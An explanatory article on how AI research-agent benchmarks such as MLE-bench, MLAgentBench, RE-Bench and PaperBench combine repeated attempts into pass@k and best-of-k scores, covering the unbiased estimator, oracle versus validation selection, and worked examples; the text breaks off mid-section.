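# How AI R&D agent benchmarks report repeated attempts: best-of-k scores in RE-Bench, MLE-bench, PaperBench, MLAgentBench and AIDE

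## What the benchmarks test and what counts as one attempt

AI research and development (AI R&D) benchmarks measure how well an AI agent can do the work of a machine learning researcher or engineer, such as training models, fixing broken code, running experiments and replicating published results. An agent is a language model that uses tools to read and write files and run programs. It looks at the output and chooses its next step, sometimes working for a whole day without human intervention. MLAgentBench, MLE-bench, RE-Bench and PaperBench are four such benchmarks, released between 2023 and 2025. MLE-bench and PaperBench come from OpenAI, and both papers propose using the scores to measure model autonomy under the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

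Agents' results vary between runs, so benchmark developers usually let an agent try each task several times and combine the results into one score. The method they use can change that score substantially. In *MLE-bench*, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) found that the same agent won a medal in 16.9% of data science competitions with one try at each and in 34.1% with eight.

All model scores from 2023 to 2025 are out of date. Agents in October 2026 are far more capable, and AI companies use them in their own research under human supervision. The ways of counting attempts have changed much less.

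### Why one run is not enough

A language model picks each next word at random, according to the probabilities it assigns to the possible words, so two runs with the same setup can differ from the first sentence on, and each later step builds on the earlier ones. Huang, Vora and colleagues (2023) read through their agents' runs on an image classification task in *MLAgentBench* and found that most bad plans came in the first few steps, and that agents had trouble recovering from them. The machine learning code is another source of randomness, since training a model twice from different random starting values gives two different models.

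Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) made the largest measurement of variation between runs in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems from real projects, using three models and two scaffolds. A scaffold is the program around a language model that gives it tools, prompts it and decides when it stops. The score from one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. Even at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove deliberate randomness from word choice, the standard deviation stayed above 1.5 points. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that, by Bjarnason et al.'s power analysis, detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs per task and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36. Most papers on agents use one run per task, and many claim gains of 2 or 3 points.

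An agent's total score can stay steady across runs while its results on individual tests change. In *AgentLens* (2026), five identical runs of one mid-range model gave overall quality scores with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale. Across those runs, 16 of the 32 test points flipped between pass and fail, 15 passed every time and one failed every time. The overall score also includes graded judgements of quality, which reduce the effect of the flips. A pure pass-or-fail score over a small set of tasks, such as MLAgentBench's 13, has no graded component to do this.

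Stronger models' results seem to vary less between attempts. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) covers agents that trace software faults to their cause. On the weaker of two models, one agent solved 62%, 69% and 76% of the cases in three passes, and a rival agent solved 66% to 71%, so a single pass of each could have ranked either one first. With the stronger model, the share of cases whose outcome changed between passes fell from about a third to 7–8%. This is only three passes on one kind of task, but it fits the intuition that repeats matter most when a task is near the limit of an agent's ability. The agents of 2023 to 2025 were often near that limit. On MLAgentBench, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus always succeeded on two tasks, never on six, and sometimes on the other five.

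### Attempts, pass@k and best-of-k

An *attempt* is one complete try by an agent at one task, from a fresh start to a final submission. Papers also call this a "run" or a "seed". Attempts are independent, which means the agent carries over no notes, code or memory from earlier attempts.

An agent's *single-attempt score*, or pass@1, is the average result of one attempt. If an agent tries three tasks four times each, and solves the first every time, the second once and the third never, its success rates are 100%, 25% and 0%. Its pass@1 is the mean of these rates, 41.7%.

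*Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, averaged over tasks. Suppose an agent makes four attempts at each of three tasks and solves the first task every time, the second once and the third never. Three of the six possible pairs of attempts at the second task include the successful one, so that task counts for 50% at k = 2. The first task stays at 100% and the third at 0%, which makes pass@2 50%. Pass@4 is 66.7%. The agent has not changed, and the whole rise comes from the second task. Tasks that an agent always or never solves contribute the same amount at every k, so the gap between pass@1 and pass@k shows how much of a benchmark consists of tasks the agent solves only some of the time.

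*ORAgentBench* (2026) reports three runs of one agent on operations research problems, which involve planning and allocation. On the 34 hard tasks, a single run succeeded about 14% of the time. At least one of the three runs succeeded on 11 tasks (32.4%), and all three succeeded on one task. Researchers use pass@k for success in at least one of k runs and pass^k for success in all k. Bjarnason and his co-authors recommend reporting both, with pass@k as an optimistic bound and pass^k as a pessimistic one.

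Pass@k is older than AI agents and comes from a 2019 paper by Kulal and colleagues. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) adopted it in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* to score a model's short Python functions. The model solved 28.8% of 164 problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. They noted that pass@k is the result of the best of k samples, as picked by an oracle that already knows the tests.

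*Best-of-k* is the highest score among k attempts, and it works for any graded result. Suppose an agent scores 10, 12, 14 and 40 out of 100 in four attempts at a task. Its average is 19 and its best-of-4 is 40. The best-of-4 depends entirely on one lucky attempt, which someone has to be able to identify. Pass@k is best-of-k for tasks graded only as success or failure.

In a best-of-k score, k is the number of complete attempts. Within one attempt, an agent may write and test dozens of programs, then submit the one it judges best. This counts as one attempt because the grader receives only one submission.

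How much search goes on inside depends largely on the scaffold. The best-known one in this field is AIDE, which the company Weco AI released in April 2024 and which Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, describe in full. AIDE keeps a tree of candidate programs and has the model improve one of them at a time. It often turns up in lists next to the benchmarks, but it is a contestant. OpenAI ran it on MLE-bench and the research organisation METR ran it on RE-Bench, and the AIDE paper reprints both sets of results beside Weco's own tests on Kaggle competitions. (Kaggle is a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a given dataset.)

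A benchmark score reflects both the model and the scaffold it runs in. Chan and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-4o in three scaffolds. It won medals in 8.7% of attempts with AIDE, 4.4% with the general-purpose scaffold OpenHands and 0.8% with MLAB, the agent from MLAgentBench. MLAB and OpenHands tended to stop early, sometimes within minutes, although they had 24 hours. AIDE kept prompting the model until time ran out or it had produced 500 candidate programs.

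Changing the scaffold can reverse the ranking of two models. In *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0% and OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2% with a scaffold that let the model decide when it was finished. When the team removed the option to finish early and changed the prompts so that the model worked in small steps, o1 scored 24.4% and Claude 16.1%. The team suspected that the new prompts suited OpenAI's models better.

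### The four benchmarks

MLAgentBench, by Huang and colleagues at Stanford, is the oldest of these benchmarks. It gives agents 13 tasks, each with a description, data and usually some starter code to improve. The tasks range from image classification on CIFAR-10, through beginner and more recent Kaggle competitions, to making a language model generate text faster. An attempt succeeds if the final result beats the baseline by at least 10% on the task's own metric. How hard this is depends on the baseline, which is a working neural network on CIFAR-10 but a trivial guess on four other tasks whose starter code does not run by itself. One such guess is 50% accuracy at telling positive film reviews from negative ones. The results also list success rates for the baseline itself, with 40.0% on one task and 42.9% on another, most likely because rerunning the unchanged starter code sometimes clears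 the bar by luck. The best agent, which used Claude 3 Opus, succeeded in 37.5% of attempts.

MLE-bench followed in October 2024. Chan and colleagues screened 586 Kaggle competitions by hand and kept 75. They judged that an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution to 22 of them in under two hours, not counting training time, and that 15 would take more than ten hours. The agent gets the competition's description and data and submits one file of predictions. A grading program ranks the file against the original human leaderboard and awards bronze, silver or gold by Kaggle's rules. Bronze requires a place in the top 10% in contests with 1,000 or more teams, and in the top 40% in contests with fewer than 250. The agent can check whether its file is valid as often as it likes, but the checker does not give a score.

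MLE-bench's main score is the share of attempts that earn any medal. An attempt without a valid submission file fails, and GPT-4o with AIDE produced a valid submission only 54.9% of the time. The abstract reports that the best agent, which used o1-preview, earned a medal "in 16.9% of competitions". This figure is an average over 16 attempts at each competition, so it does not mean that o1-preview earns medals in the same 13 competitions every time.

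METR published RE-Bench in November 2024. It has seven open-ended research engineering tasks, including speeding up a small GPU program, fine-tuning GPT-2 to answer questions, and building an agent that solves programming contests in Rust. METR also had human experts do the tasks. Starace and colleagues report that most of the tasks come with a scoring function, which the agent can use to measure exactly how well it is doing. On those tasks, the agent does not have to guess which of its drafts is best, whereas MLE-bench and PaperBench keep the grader out of the agent's reach.

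PaperBench, from April 2025, has agents replicate 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The agent gets the paper and some clarifications, but may not look at the original code. It has to write a code repository with a script that reproduces the results, which the evaluators then run on a fresh machine. Each paper has a rubric that one of its authors helped write. The rubrics are trees that end in individual pass-or-fail requirements, 8,316 in all. Some requirements concern whether the code looks right, some whether an experiment ran, and some whether the results match the paper, so an agent can earn partial credit without reproducing any findings. A language model, o3-mini, grades each requirement. Compared with human grades on partial replications of five papers, its grades had an F1 score of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement. It can also grade the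 same submission differently on different occasions, which adds another source of noise.

A submission's Replication Score in PaperBench is the weighted share of requirements it meets, and the headline score is the average over the 20 papers. The total of 8,316 requirements can mislead, because one paper has 1,963 of them and another has only 69, but each paper counts for a twentieth of the result. For statistical purposes, PaperBench therefore has 20 tasks.

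| | Tasks | Metric | Runs per task | Time cap per run | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLAgentBench (2023) | 13 | Share of runs that beat the baseline by 10% | 8 | 5 hours and 50 actions (30 for GPT-4) | – |
| MLE-bench (2024) | 75 | Share of attempts that earn any medal | 3; 16 for o1-preview and 36 for GPT-4o, both with AIDE | 24 hours | 36 virtual CPUs, 440 GB memory, one Nvidia A10 GPU |
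| RE-Bench (2024) | 7 | Average task score | – | 6 hours in the AIDE comparison | – |
| PaperBench (2025) | 20 | Average Replication Score | 3 | 12 hours | One Nvidia A10 GPU |

A dash means a missing figure, not a zero. The caps are the ones the teams chose for their own experiments. PaperBench's rules, for instance, do not limit time or computing power and only encourage researchers to report what they used.

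Cost probably explains much of the variation in the column on runs. Huang and colleagues paid about $60 to take GPT-4-turbo through all of MLAgentBench once, and they could afford eight runs of everything. One full pass through MLE-bench takes 1,800 GPU-hours, not counting the cost of the language model, so the 36 passes with GPT-4o could have used up to 64,800 GPU-hours. On PaperBench, Starace and colleagues estimate $400 for one 12-hour run of o1 on one paper and $8,000 for all 20, plus $66 per paper for grading.

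## How many attempts were allowed and how they became one score

Researchers who run an agent several times on a task can report the average result or whether any run succeeded. Huang and colleagues ran every MLAgentBench task eight times and published the average. Chan and colleagues published the average for MLE-bench and also estimated how often an agent would win at least one medal in several attempts. That estimate was about twice the average.

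MLE-bench tested o1-preview 16 times and GPT-4o 36 times on each competition, in separate runs that didn't let an agent try again after a failure. It used these runs to calculate how often each agent would have won a medal with k attempts.

### The pass@k formula

Chan and colleagues took their formula from Chen and colleagues:

$$\text{pass@}k = \text{average over competitions of}\left[1 - \frac{C(n-c,\,k)}{C(n,\,k)}\right]$$

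Here n is the number of attempts the agent made at a competition, c is the number that won a medal, and k is the number of attempts in the score. C(n, k) is the number of groups of k attempts that can be picked from the n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of those groups in which every attempt failed. The fraction is therefore the share of groups with no medal, and 1 minus the fraction is the share with at least one.

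Suppose an agent wins a medal in 2 of 16 attempts at a competition. There are 12,870 ways to pick 8 of the 16 attempts, and 3,003 of them include neither medal-winning attempt, so pass@8 is 1 − 3,003/12,870, or 0.77. MLE-bench's headline score uses the same formula with k = 1, which here gives 2/16, the ordinary success rate.

A more obvious method starts with the agent's 2 medals in 16 attempts, which give a chance of about 1/8 per attempt. The chance of eight failures in a row is then (7/8)^8, or 0.34, which leaves 0.66 for at least one medal. Statisticians call this a plug-in estimate because it uses the measured success rate in place of the true one. It is 11 percentage points lower than the formula's answer from the same data.

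The plug-in estimate would be right if the agent's true chance were exactly 1/8. But 2 out of 16 is only a measurement, and an agent with a true chance of 1/8 will often win some other number of medals. The table shows both estimates when the true chance is 1/8, which makes the right answer 0.66.

| Medals in 16 attempts | How often this happens | Formula's pass@8 | Plug-in pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
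| 0 | 12% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 29% | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 19% | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 9% | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| 5 or more | 4% | 0.99 to 1 | 0.95 to 1 |
| Average | | 0.66 | 0.57 |

The plug-in estimate is too low on average, at 0.57, because unlucky samples lower it more than lucky ones raise it. With no medals it is 0.66 too low, but with four medals it is only 0.24 too high, because a probability can't exceed 1. The formula is also wrong for most individual samples, but it is unbiased, meaning that its errors cancel out and its average is exactly right.

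The errors cancel because every group of eight attempts, chosen from the 16 before seeing the results, has the same chance of containing only failures. If p is the chance of a medal in one attempt, that chance is (1 − p)^8, since the attempts are independent. The expected share of the 12,870 possible groups that contain only failures is therefore also (1 − p)^8. The groups overlap heavily, which makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it. Chen and colleagues prove the same result algebraically. They also explain that the plug-in estimate is off because it effectively draws eight attempts with replacement, so it can count the same failed attempt several times.

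Averaging over 75 competitions does not fix the plug-in estimate, because the estimate is biased low in every competition where the agent sometimes wins. The bias shrinks with more runs. If the agent has a 1/8 chance of winning on each run, the estimate averages 0.57 with 16 runs and about 0.62 with 36. OpenAI ran o1-preview 16 times and GPT-4o 36 times on MLE-bench, so the plug-in estimate would have favoured GPT-4o just because it had more runs. Chen and colleagues found that some of this bias remains even when n is more than five times k, and warned that results "can seem better with more samples".

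The formula works only if the n attempts are independent. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises evaluations of generated code that set n to the number of test cases for a single submission instead of the number of attempts. Agent benchmarks could make a similar mistake by counting each candidate program that AIDE writes within one attempt. These programs build on one another, so together they count as n = 1.

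### Why the curve stops at half the runs

Chan and colleagues plot pass@k for values of k from 1 up to n/2, where n is the number of runs. The curve for o1-preview, which had 16 runs, stops at k = 8. GPT-4o's 36 runs would allow k = 18. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and the two general-purpose scaffolds had three runs each, so they have only a single-attempt score.

The MLE-bench paper gives no reason for limiting k to half the number of runs. It may simply have followed Chen and colleagues, who used 200 samples per problem and kept k at or below 100. The limit does help reduce noise. When k equals n, there is only one possible group of runs, so a competition scores 1 if any run won a medal and 0 otherwise, and one lucky run can move the score from 0 to 1. With 16 runs and k = 8, one lucky medal moves it from 0 to 0.50. The formula is still unbiased at k = n, but it is noisiest there. *Beyond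 Pass@k* similarly calls for n to be reasonably large relative to k.

A team that follows this rule needs 2k runs per task to report a best-of-k score. A best-of-3 score takes six runs per task, which is more than most research benchmarks have used.

### MLE-bench's results

The score for o1-preview rose from 16.9% at k = 1 to 34.1% at k = 8, or from about 13 of the 75 competitions to about 26. GPT-4o's score rose from 8.7% at k = 1 to 17.0% at k = 6, so it scored about the same with six attempts as o1-preview did with one, though the six attempts took up to six times as many hours.

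Repeated attempts doubled the agents' scores, but the scores would have risen much more if each attempt had the same chance of a medal in every competition. With a 16.9% chance per attempt, o1-preview would win at least one medal in 77% of competitions after eight attempts. GPT-4o would reach 42% after six. Both agents' actual scores were less than half of these figures.

An agent's average success rate on one attempt isn't enough to calculate its best-of-k score, because its chances differ a lot between tasks. Chen and colleagues give three programming problems that their model solved with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per sample, an average of 36%. With eight samples, the model almost certainly solves the first problem, and it solves the second 77% of the time and the third 4% of the time, which averages about 60%. If the model had a 36% chance on each problem, the average would be 97%.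 The actual figure is lower because extra samples help little on the problem the model already usually solves, and eight are far too few for the hardest one.

So o1-preview's medals must come from a minority of the competitions. Its published scores roughly fit a simple model in which it had a 50% chance of a medal in 26 competitions and no chance in the other 49. This model gives 17.3% at k = 1 and 34.5% at k = 8, close to the published 16.9% and 34.1%. GPT-4o's scores fit a 50% chance in 13 competitions and none in the other 62. In this model, o1-preview could win medals in twice as many competitions as GPT-4o but was no more reliable in the ones where it could win. The real chances must vary more than this, and other mixtures would fit two scores just as well, so the model is only a rough guide.

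Difficulty explains only part of the clustering. The agent won medals with o1-preview in 34.3% of attempts at the 22 competitions that Chan and colleagues rated easiest, 8.8% at the 38 in the middle and 10.0% at the 15 hardest. If every competition within a group had the same chance of a medal per attempt, pass@8 would still be 66%. So most of the variation must be between competitions of similar difficulty.

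The breakdown by problem type fits this. The paper divides the competitions into 19 categories, and o1-preview won no medals in eight of them, including image segmentation, object detection and forecasting. In three others it won medals in more than 40% of attempts, including 60.0% in image regression, where a program predicts a number from a picture. Bad luck is a poor explanation for eight categories without a medal, because even a category with one competition had 16 attempts, and at a 16.9% chance per attempt all 16 would fail only about 5% of the time. Chan and colleagues also found that the agents struggled with competitions held after 2022, which are often harder.

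Repeated attempts can make almost no difference to a strong agent's score on tasks that suit it. *cua-speedrun* (2026) tests how fast agents operate a computer, not how well they do research, but it uses the same method of averaging over every possible group of k runs. OpenAI's Astra model, at a low-effort setting, completed 42 of 50 tasks in all five runs, two tasks in four runs and six tasks in none. Its score rises only from 87.2% for one attempt to 88% for the best of five, because only two tasks had mixed results.

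Pass@k also rewards variety between attempts. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for one of their models was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Higher temperatures produce samples that are worse on average but more varied, and pass@k requires only one to be correct. An erratic agent can therefore score lower than a consistent one on average but higher on pass@k.

### MLAgentBench's averages and a different ranking

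This can be checked on MLAgentBench because Huang and colleagues publish every model's success rate on every task. With eight runs per task, a rate of 12.5% means one success and 25% means two, and these counts are enough to calculate pass@k. The table below gives the published average success rates and two columns that are not in the paper, which are calculated from the per-task rates.

| Model | Average success rate | Pass@4 | Tasks solved at least once in 8 runs |
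|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 37.5% | 50.5% | 7 of 13 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 26.0% | 47.7% | 7 of 13 |
| Claude 2.1 | 26.0% | 48.4% | 7 of 13 |
| GPT-4 | 19.2% | 44.9% | 8 of 13 |
| Gemini Pro | 18.3% | 26.4% | 4 of 13 |
| Claude 1.0 | 16.3% | 37.8% | 7 of 13 |
| Mixtral | 3.8% | 13.7% | 3 of 13 |

Claude 3 Opus has nearly twice GPT-4's average success rate, but GPT-4 solved more tasks at least once. Claude 1.0 has the second-lowest average, yet it solved as many tasks at least once as Claude 3 Opus. Opus was far more reliable on the tasks it could do, while GPT-4 had more single successes. The average is more useful for deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised, and the count is more useful for judging whether a model could ever do a task.

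GPT-4's lead is weak, though, because it overtakes Opus only at k = 6. Under MLE-bench's rule of stopping at half the runs, the curves would end at k = 4, with Opus still ahead. GPT-4 also solved three of its eight tasks only once in eight runs. If its chance of solving each of those three is 1/8 per run, a new set of eight runs would solve each of them at least once only 28% of the time.

The eight tasks GPT-4 solved at least once include the two that the baseline sometimes solves: detecting aircraft condensation trails in satellite images (40.0% success rate) and predicting the output of classic algorithms (42.9%). If the unchanged starter code succeeds that often, eight attempts would "solve" each task at least 98% of the time without any work by an agent. Counting only the best of several attempts gives any luck in the grading more influence. Without these two tasks, GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo,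 Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Opus each solved six tasks at least once.

GPT-4 was allowed 30 actions per run, while the other models got 50. It might have solved more with 50, although longer runs tended to make the results worse for most of the models.

The paper also reports an average that is closer to a best-of-k score. For each model and task, it averages the improvement over the baseline, but only among runs that ended with a valid submission. On predicting house prices, GPT-4 succeeded in one run out of eight and Claude 3 Opus in all eight, yet both get an average improvement of 100% because failed runs that produced no valid file are left out. Over all 13 tasks, GPT-4 ranks first on this measure, with 41.3% against 26.1% for Opus. Huang and colleagues caution that the average may exaggerate GPT-4's lead, since much of the lead comes from the condensation trail task, where GPT-4's improvement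 was 143.3%. Without that task, the lead shrinks from 15 points to about 4, calculated from the same table.

An average success rate can also mislead when used to estimate the cost of retrying. Huang and colleagues divide the $60 for one pass with GPT-4-turbo by its 26% success rate to get an expected cost of $231 to accomplish a task. But the $60 covered 13 tasks, so each run cost under $5, and the same division gives about $18 per success. Even that figure assumes the same chance of success on every task. GPT-4-turbo solved the house prices task in seven of eight runs, so a success there cost little more than one run, while on six other tasks it never succeeded.

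### Research benchmarks that report the best of a few runs

PaperBench scores agents by their average over three runs per paper, but it scored its human participants by their best of three. The average is also the main score in most later benchmarks of AI research. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) describes AIRS-Bench, where agents work for 24 hours without starter code and the score is an average over all tasks and seeds. The number of runs can still affect this score, because the scale for each task starts from the worst score that any agent got. Extra runs can lower that worst score but never raise it, and lowering it raises the other scores.

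*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) has the clearest published comparison of the two kinds of score. The team removed the proposed method from each of five award-level papers from 2025 conferences. The agent gets the data, the evaluation code and the older methods the paper compared against, and has to invent something better. The team ran an agent based on GPT-5 three times on each task, with limits of 12 hours and $10 per run. They divided each result by the score of the removed method, so 1.0 means the agent matched the paper.

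| Task | Average of 3 runs | Best of 3 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| Splitting materials science text into tokens | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| Matching images and text | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| Explaining time series predictions | 0.64 | 1.07 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| Average | 0.39 | 0.76 |

The best-of-3 score is nearly twice the average. On the materials science task it is three times the average, because two of the three runs produced no result and scored zero. The older methods supplied with the tasks would average about 0.95 on this scale, by arithmetic on the paper's results, so the score in the right-hand column doesn't mean that the agent gets three quarters of the way to published research. In continual learning, the agent's best run scored 0.94, but its accuracy was 80.4%, compared with 86.75% for the method it was given and 88.0% for the published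 one.

Only one run out of 15 beat the older methods, on the task of explaining time series predictions. The agent's best result there was 27% higher than the published method on one metric and 13% lower on the other. Garikaparthi and colleagues describe the best-of-3 score as the agent's ceiling and say that it does not represent typical behaviour. That is fair, and printing both columns lets readers see the gap. With only three runs, though, the ceiling is a rough estimate, since one more or one fewer lucky run would change it a lot.

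*FML-bench* (2026) reports the average of three runs in its main results and the best of three in an appendix. It explains that the best-of-three table shows how well each agent can do on a task given three attempts, and that the gap between the tables measures how much an agent gains from variation between runs. This arrangement seems sensible because the score that people quote is for a typical run, and readers who need the best-of-three score can still find it.

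For graded scores like these, a team with more than k runs can do as MLE-bench does and average the best result over every possible group of k. The four attempts in the earlier example, which score 10, 12, 14 and 40, form six possible pairs. The best results in those pairs are 12, 14, 40, 14, 40 and 40, so the best-of-2 score is 26.7. *cua-speedrun* uses this method for tasks with partial credit. The research benchmarks that ran each task three times and reported the best of three had only one possible group per task.

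An average and a standard deviation can sometimes reveal the best run's score. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can rediscover the findings of published papers and reports the average of three runs. On one task, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code scored 66.7 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 47.1, which is what two perfect runs and one complete failure would give. A best-of-3 score would have been 100. Across all tasks, Claude Code averaged 46.7, the highest of any system in the study.

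Teams also differ in how they score runs that fail to produce anything. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) runs agents three times on MLAgentBench and on a similar set of tasks, MLGym. On MLGym's image classification task, one model had one valid run out of three and an average accuracy of 0.243, so the valid run must have scored about 0.73 and the other two counted as zero. Huang and colleagues' rule for average improvement would have excluded the invalid runs, making the average for the same three attempts about 0.73, or three times as high.

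A best-of-k score cannot be calculated from an average alone. *The FM Agent* (2025) reports that its system won medals in 43.56% of MLE-bench attempts, averaged over three runs, which works out to 98 medals in 225 attempts. If the agent won medals in the same competitions every time, its best-of-three score would be about 44%. If the medals were spread as evenly as possible, it would have won at least one in each of the 75 competitions, for a best-of-three score of 100%. The actual score is somewhere between these, and only the results for each competition could narrow the range. Because 43.56% is an average over single attempts, it can be compared with o1-preview's 16.9% with one attempt, but not with its 34.1% with eight.

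## Who picks the winning attempt

A best-of-k score depends on someone being able to tell which of the k attempts is best. A benchmark team can grade all k because it has the answers. Someone using an agent on a new problem has no answers and has to choose using scores the agent can measure itself. *Oracle selection* means choosing with the benchmark's hidden grader. *Selection by validation* means choosing the attempt that does best on data the agent can see, then grading only that one.

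The best attempt can be selected at two points. Within a run, the agent picks which of its programs to submit. Across runs, the evaluator either averages the submissions' scores or counts only the best. In MLE-bench's scores for AIDE, the agent uses validation results to choose a submission within each run, while pass@k uses the hidden grader's results to select across runs.

### How AIDE chooses within a run

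AIDE treats a machine learning task as a search for the program with the highest score. Jiang and colleagues write the search as a loop:

1. AIDE starts with an empty tree and an empty program.
2. The language model gets the program AIDE is currently working on, plus a summary of earlier candidates and their scores, and writes a new program.
3. AIDE runs the new program and gets its validation score, which is its score on data held back from training.
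4. AIDE adds the program and its score to the tree, linked to the program it came from.
5. A fixed rule picks the next program to work on, and the loop goes back to step 2.
6. When the budget runs out, AIDE returns the program with the highest validation score in the whole tree.

The rule in step 5 has three options. AIDE first has the model write several drafts from scratch, each with a short plan and a single-file program. If a program crashes, the model gets the error log and has a limited number of tries to repair it. Otherwise, the model makes one change to the best working program, such as a different optimiser, so that the effect of that change shows up in the score.

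One AIDE attempt is therefore already the best of many candidates, up to 500 on MLE-bench (although Chan et al. list 2,000 steps in their settings). Even the pass@1 score is for a selected candidate, and pass@8 is the best of eight such attempts.

The OpenAI team changed AIDE's selection rule for MLE-bench. Under the original rule, a program with an excellent validation score could win the search without writing a submission file, and the attempt would then fail. The modified AIDE marks any program that leaves no submission file as buggy, which sends it for repair. When AIDE picks a solution, it now considers whether the program produced a valid file as well as its score. Neither change gives AIDE any information about the hidden test data. Even with these changes, o1-preview with AIDE failed to produce a valid submission in 17.2% of attempts.

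### Why pass@k is oracle selection

Only MLE-bench's hidden grader can show which of the k submissions won a medal, because the validation server checks only a file's format. Kaggle's human competitors could often submit up to five times a day and see each score on a public leaderboard, which covers a different part of the test data from the private leaderboard that decides the medals. Choosing still wasn't easy, as submissions sometimes overfit to the public leaderboard, a problem that led Chan and colleagues to use the private one for MLE-bench.

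Suppose someone runs o1-preview eight times on a new problem and has to hand in one result. If they pick at random, their chance of a medal is the pass@1 score of 16.9%, however many runs they do. If they could use the hidden grader to pick the best run, it would be 34.1%. If they pick the run with the best validation score, their chance is probably somewhere in between. Validation scores from different runs are hard to compare, though, because each run may have split the data differently.

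On MLE-bench, AIDE selects among its solutions within each run, and the pass@6 grader then selects among runs. Jiang and colleagues report that GPT-4o and o1-preview nearly double their medals between pass@1 and pass@6, and they credit AIDE's persistent iteration. But pass@1 already includes that iteration, so the further gain comes from five more independent runs and a grader that finds the medals. The other scaffolds might have gained just as much from repeated runs, but MLE-bench has no pass@6 scores for them.

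The same label can also refer to either layer. In MLE-bench's results, "any medal" refers to a single attempt. *ScienceFlow* (2026), which presents an agent for long research tasks, uses "Any-Medal" for a medal in at least one of three runs. By that count, the agent won medals in 54 of the 75 competitions (72.0%). This is pass@3 with oracle selection, so it can't be compared with MLE-bench's headline score. *ScienceFlow* calls the count descriptive and uses a medal rate per run in its main results.

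*ScienceFlow* also uses the hidden grader to decide when a run is finished. It reports the cost of each run up to the first result that would have won a medal, and counts 35 competitions with such a result within four hours. A user would not know that a result was good enough for a medal and would probably keep paying, so the reported costs are lower bounds on what a medal would cost in practice.

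Most tasks in METR's RE-Bench come with a scoring function that the agent can run, according to the PaperBench paper. Someone with eight runs could score all eight submissions and keep the best, so they could actually achieve the best-of-8 score, using eight times the resources of one run. A reliable score also helps the search within a run. Jiang and colleagues single out speeding up a GPU program as a task with a robust evaluation signal, and AIDE did better on it than the human experts. On any RE-Bench task without a scoring function, choosing between runs would be as hard as on MLE-bench.

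### What an imperfect choice costs

For graded scores, a simple model shows how much selection can add. Assume that an agent's test scores on a task follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ. The best of k independent attempts then beats the average attempt by

$$\text{oracle gain} = m_k \times \sigma$$

Here m_k is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two attempts, 1.03 for four, 1.42 for eight and 1.77 for sixteen.

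Selection by validation depends on ρ, the correlation between an attempt's validation score and its test score. If ρ is 1, validation always picks the true winner, and if ρ is 0, it is no better than a random pick. An attempt that is one standard deviation above average on validation is, on average, only ρ standard deviations above average on the test. The attempt with the best validation score is m_k standard deviations above average on validation, which gives

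$$\text{gain by validation} = \rho \times m_k \times \sigma$$

The table shows both gains when σ is 10 points and ρ is 0.6.

| Attempts | Oracle gain | Gain by validation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 10.3 | 6.2 |
| 8 | 14.2 | 8.5 |
| 16 | 17.7 | 10.6 |

In this example, a best-of-8 score would overstate what a user gets by 5.7 points, and a best-of-16 score by 7.1. The values of σ and ρ are only illustrative, and real scores are rarely normal, but more attempts should still widen the gap between the published score and the one a user can reach as long as validation is imperfect.

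The winner's validation score also overstates its test score. A correlation of 0.6 could arise if the validation score equals the test score plus random error with a standard deviation of 13.3 points. The best validation score among eight attempts would then be about 23.7 points above average, but that attempt's test score would be only 8.5 points above average. The difference is luck, because picking the highest validation score favours attempts whose errors happened to be positive.

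Selection also gets harder as the candidates become more alike. If σ falls from 10 points to 5 while the error stays at 13.3, ρ drops to 0.35. Selecting by validation score then gains 2.5 points, compared with 7.1 for an oracle. This matters for AIDE because it spends most of a successful search making single changes to its best program, so the late candidates may differ by less than the error in their scores.

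### Early signs of bad choices

MLAgentBench graded only the final state of the agent's files. An agent that found a good solution and then damaged it got no credit for the earlier version, and Huang and colleagues found that most models did worse with more steps. AIDE avoids this problem by keeping every candidate in its tree and choosing the one with the best validation score as its final answer.

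An agent can still pick the wrong attempt if its validation scores are misleading. Chan and colleagues ran GPT-4o with AIDE for 100 hours per competition and graded the program AIDE currently ranked best every hour. The number of medals rose over the run but sometimes fell from one hour to the next, which they attribute to AIDE's imperfect selection of its best attempt. AIDE's search tree still contained the earlier programs, so AIDE must have replaced a medal-winning program with one that scored better on validation but worse on the test.

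### Measured gaps on MLE-bench

Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) measured the size of this effect in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*. The team, mostly at Meta, rebuilt AIDE, added agents that search in other ways, and ran them on the 22 easiest MLE-bench competitions with the DeepSeek R1 model. Each candidate's validation score was its average in five-fold cross-validation, where a program trains on four fifths of the data and is tested on the remaining fifth, once for each fifth.

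The team compared three setups. In the normal one, the agent used validation scores both to guide the search and to choose its submission. In the second, validation scores were still used to guide the search, but the submission was chosen by its hidden test score. In the third, hidden test scores were used for both.

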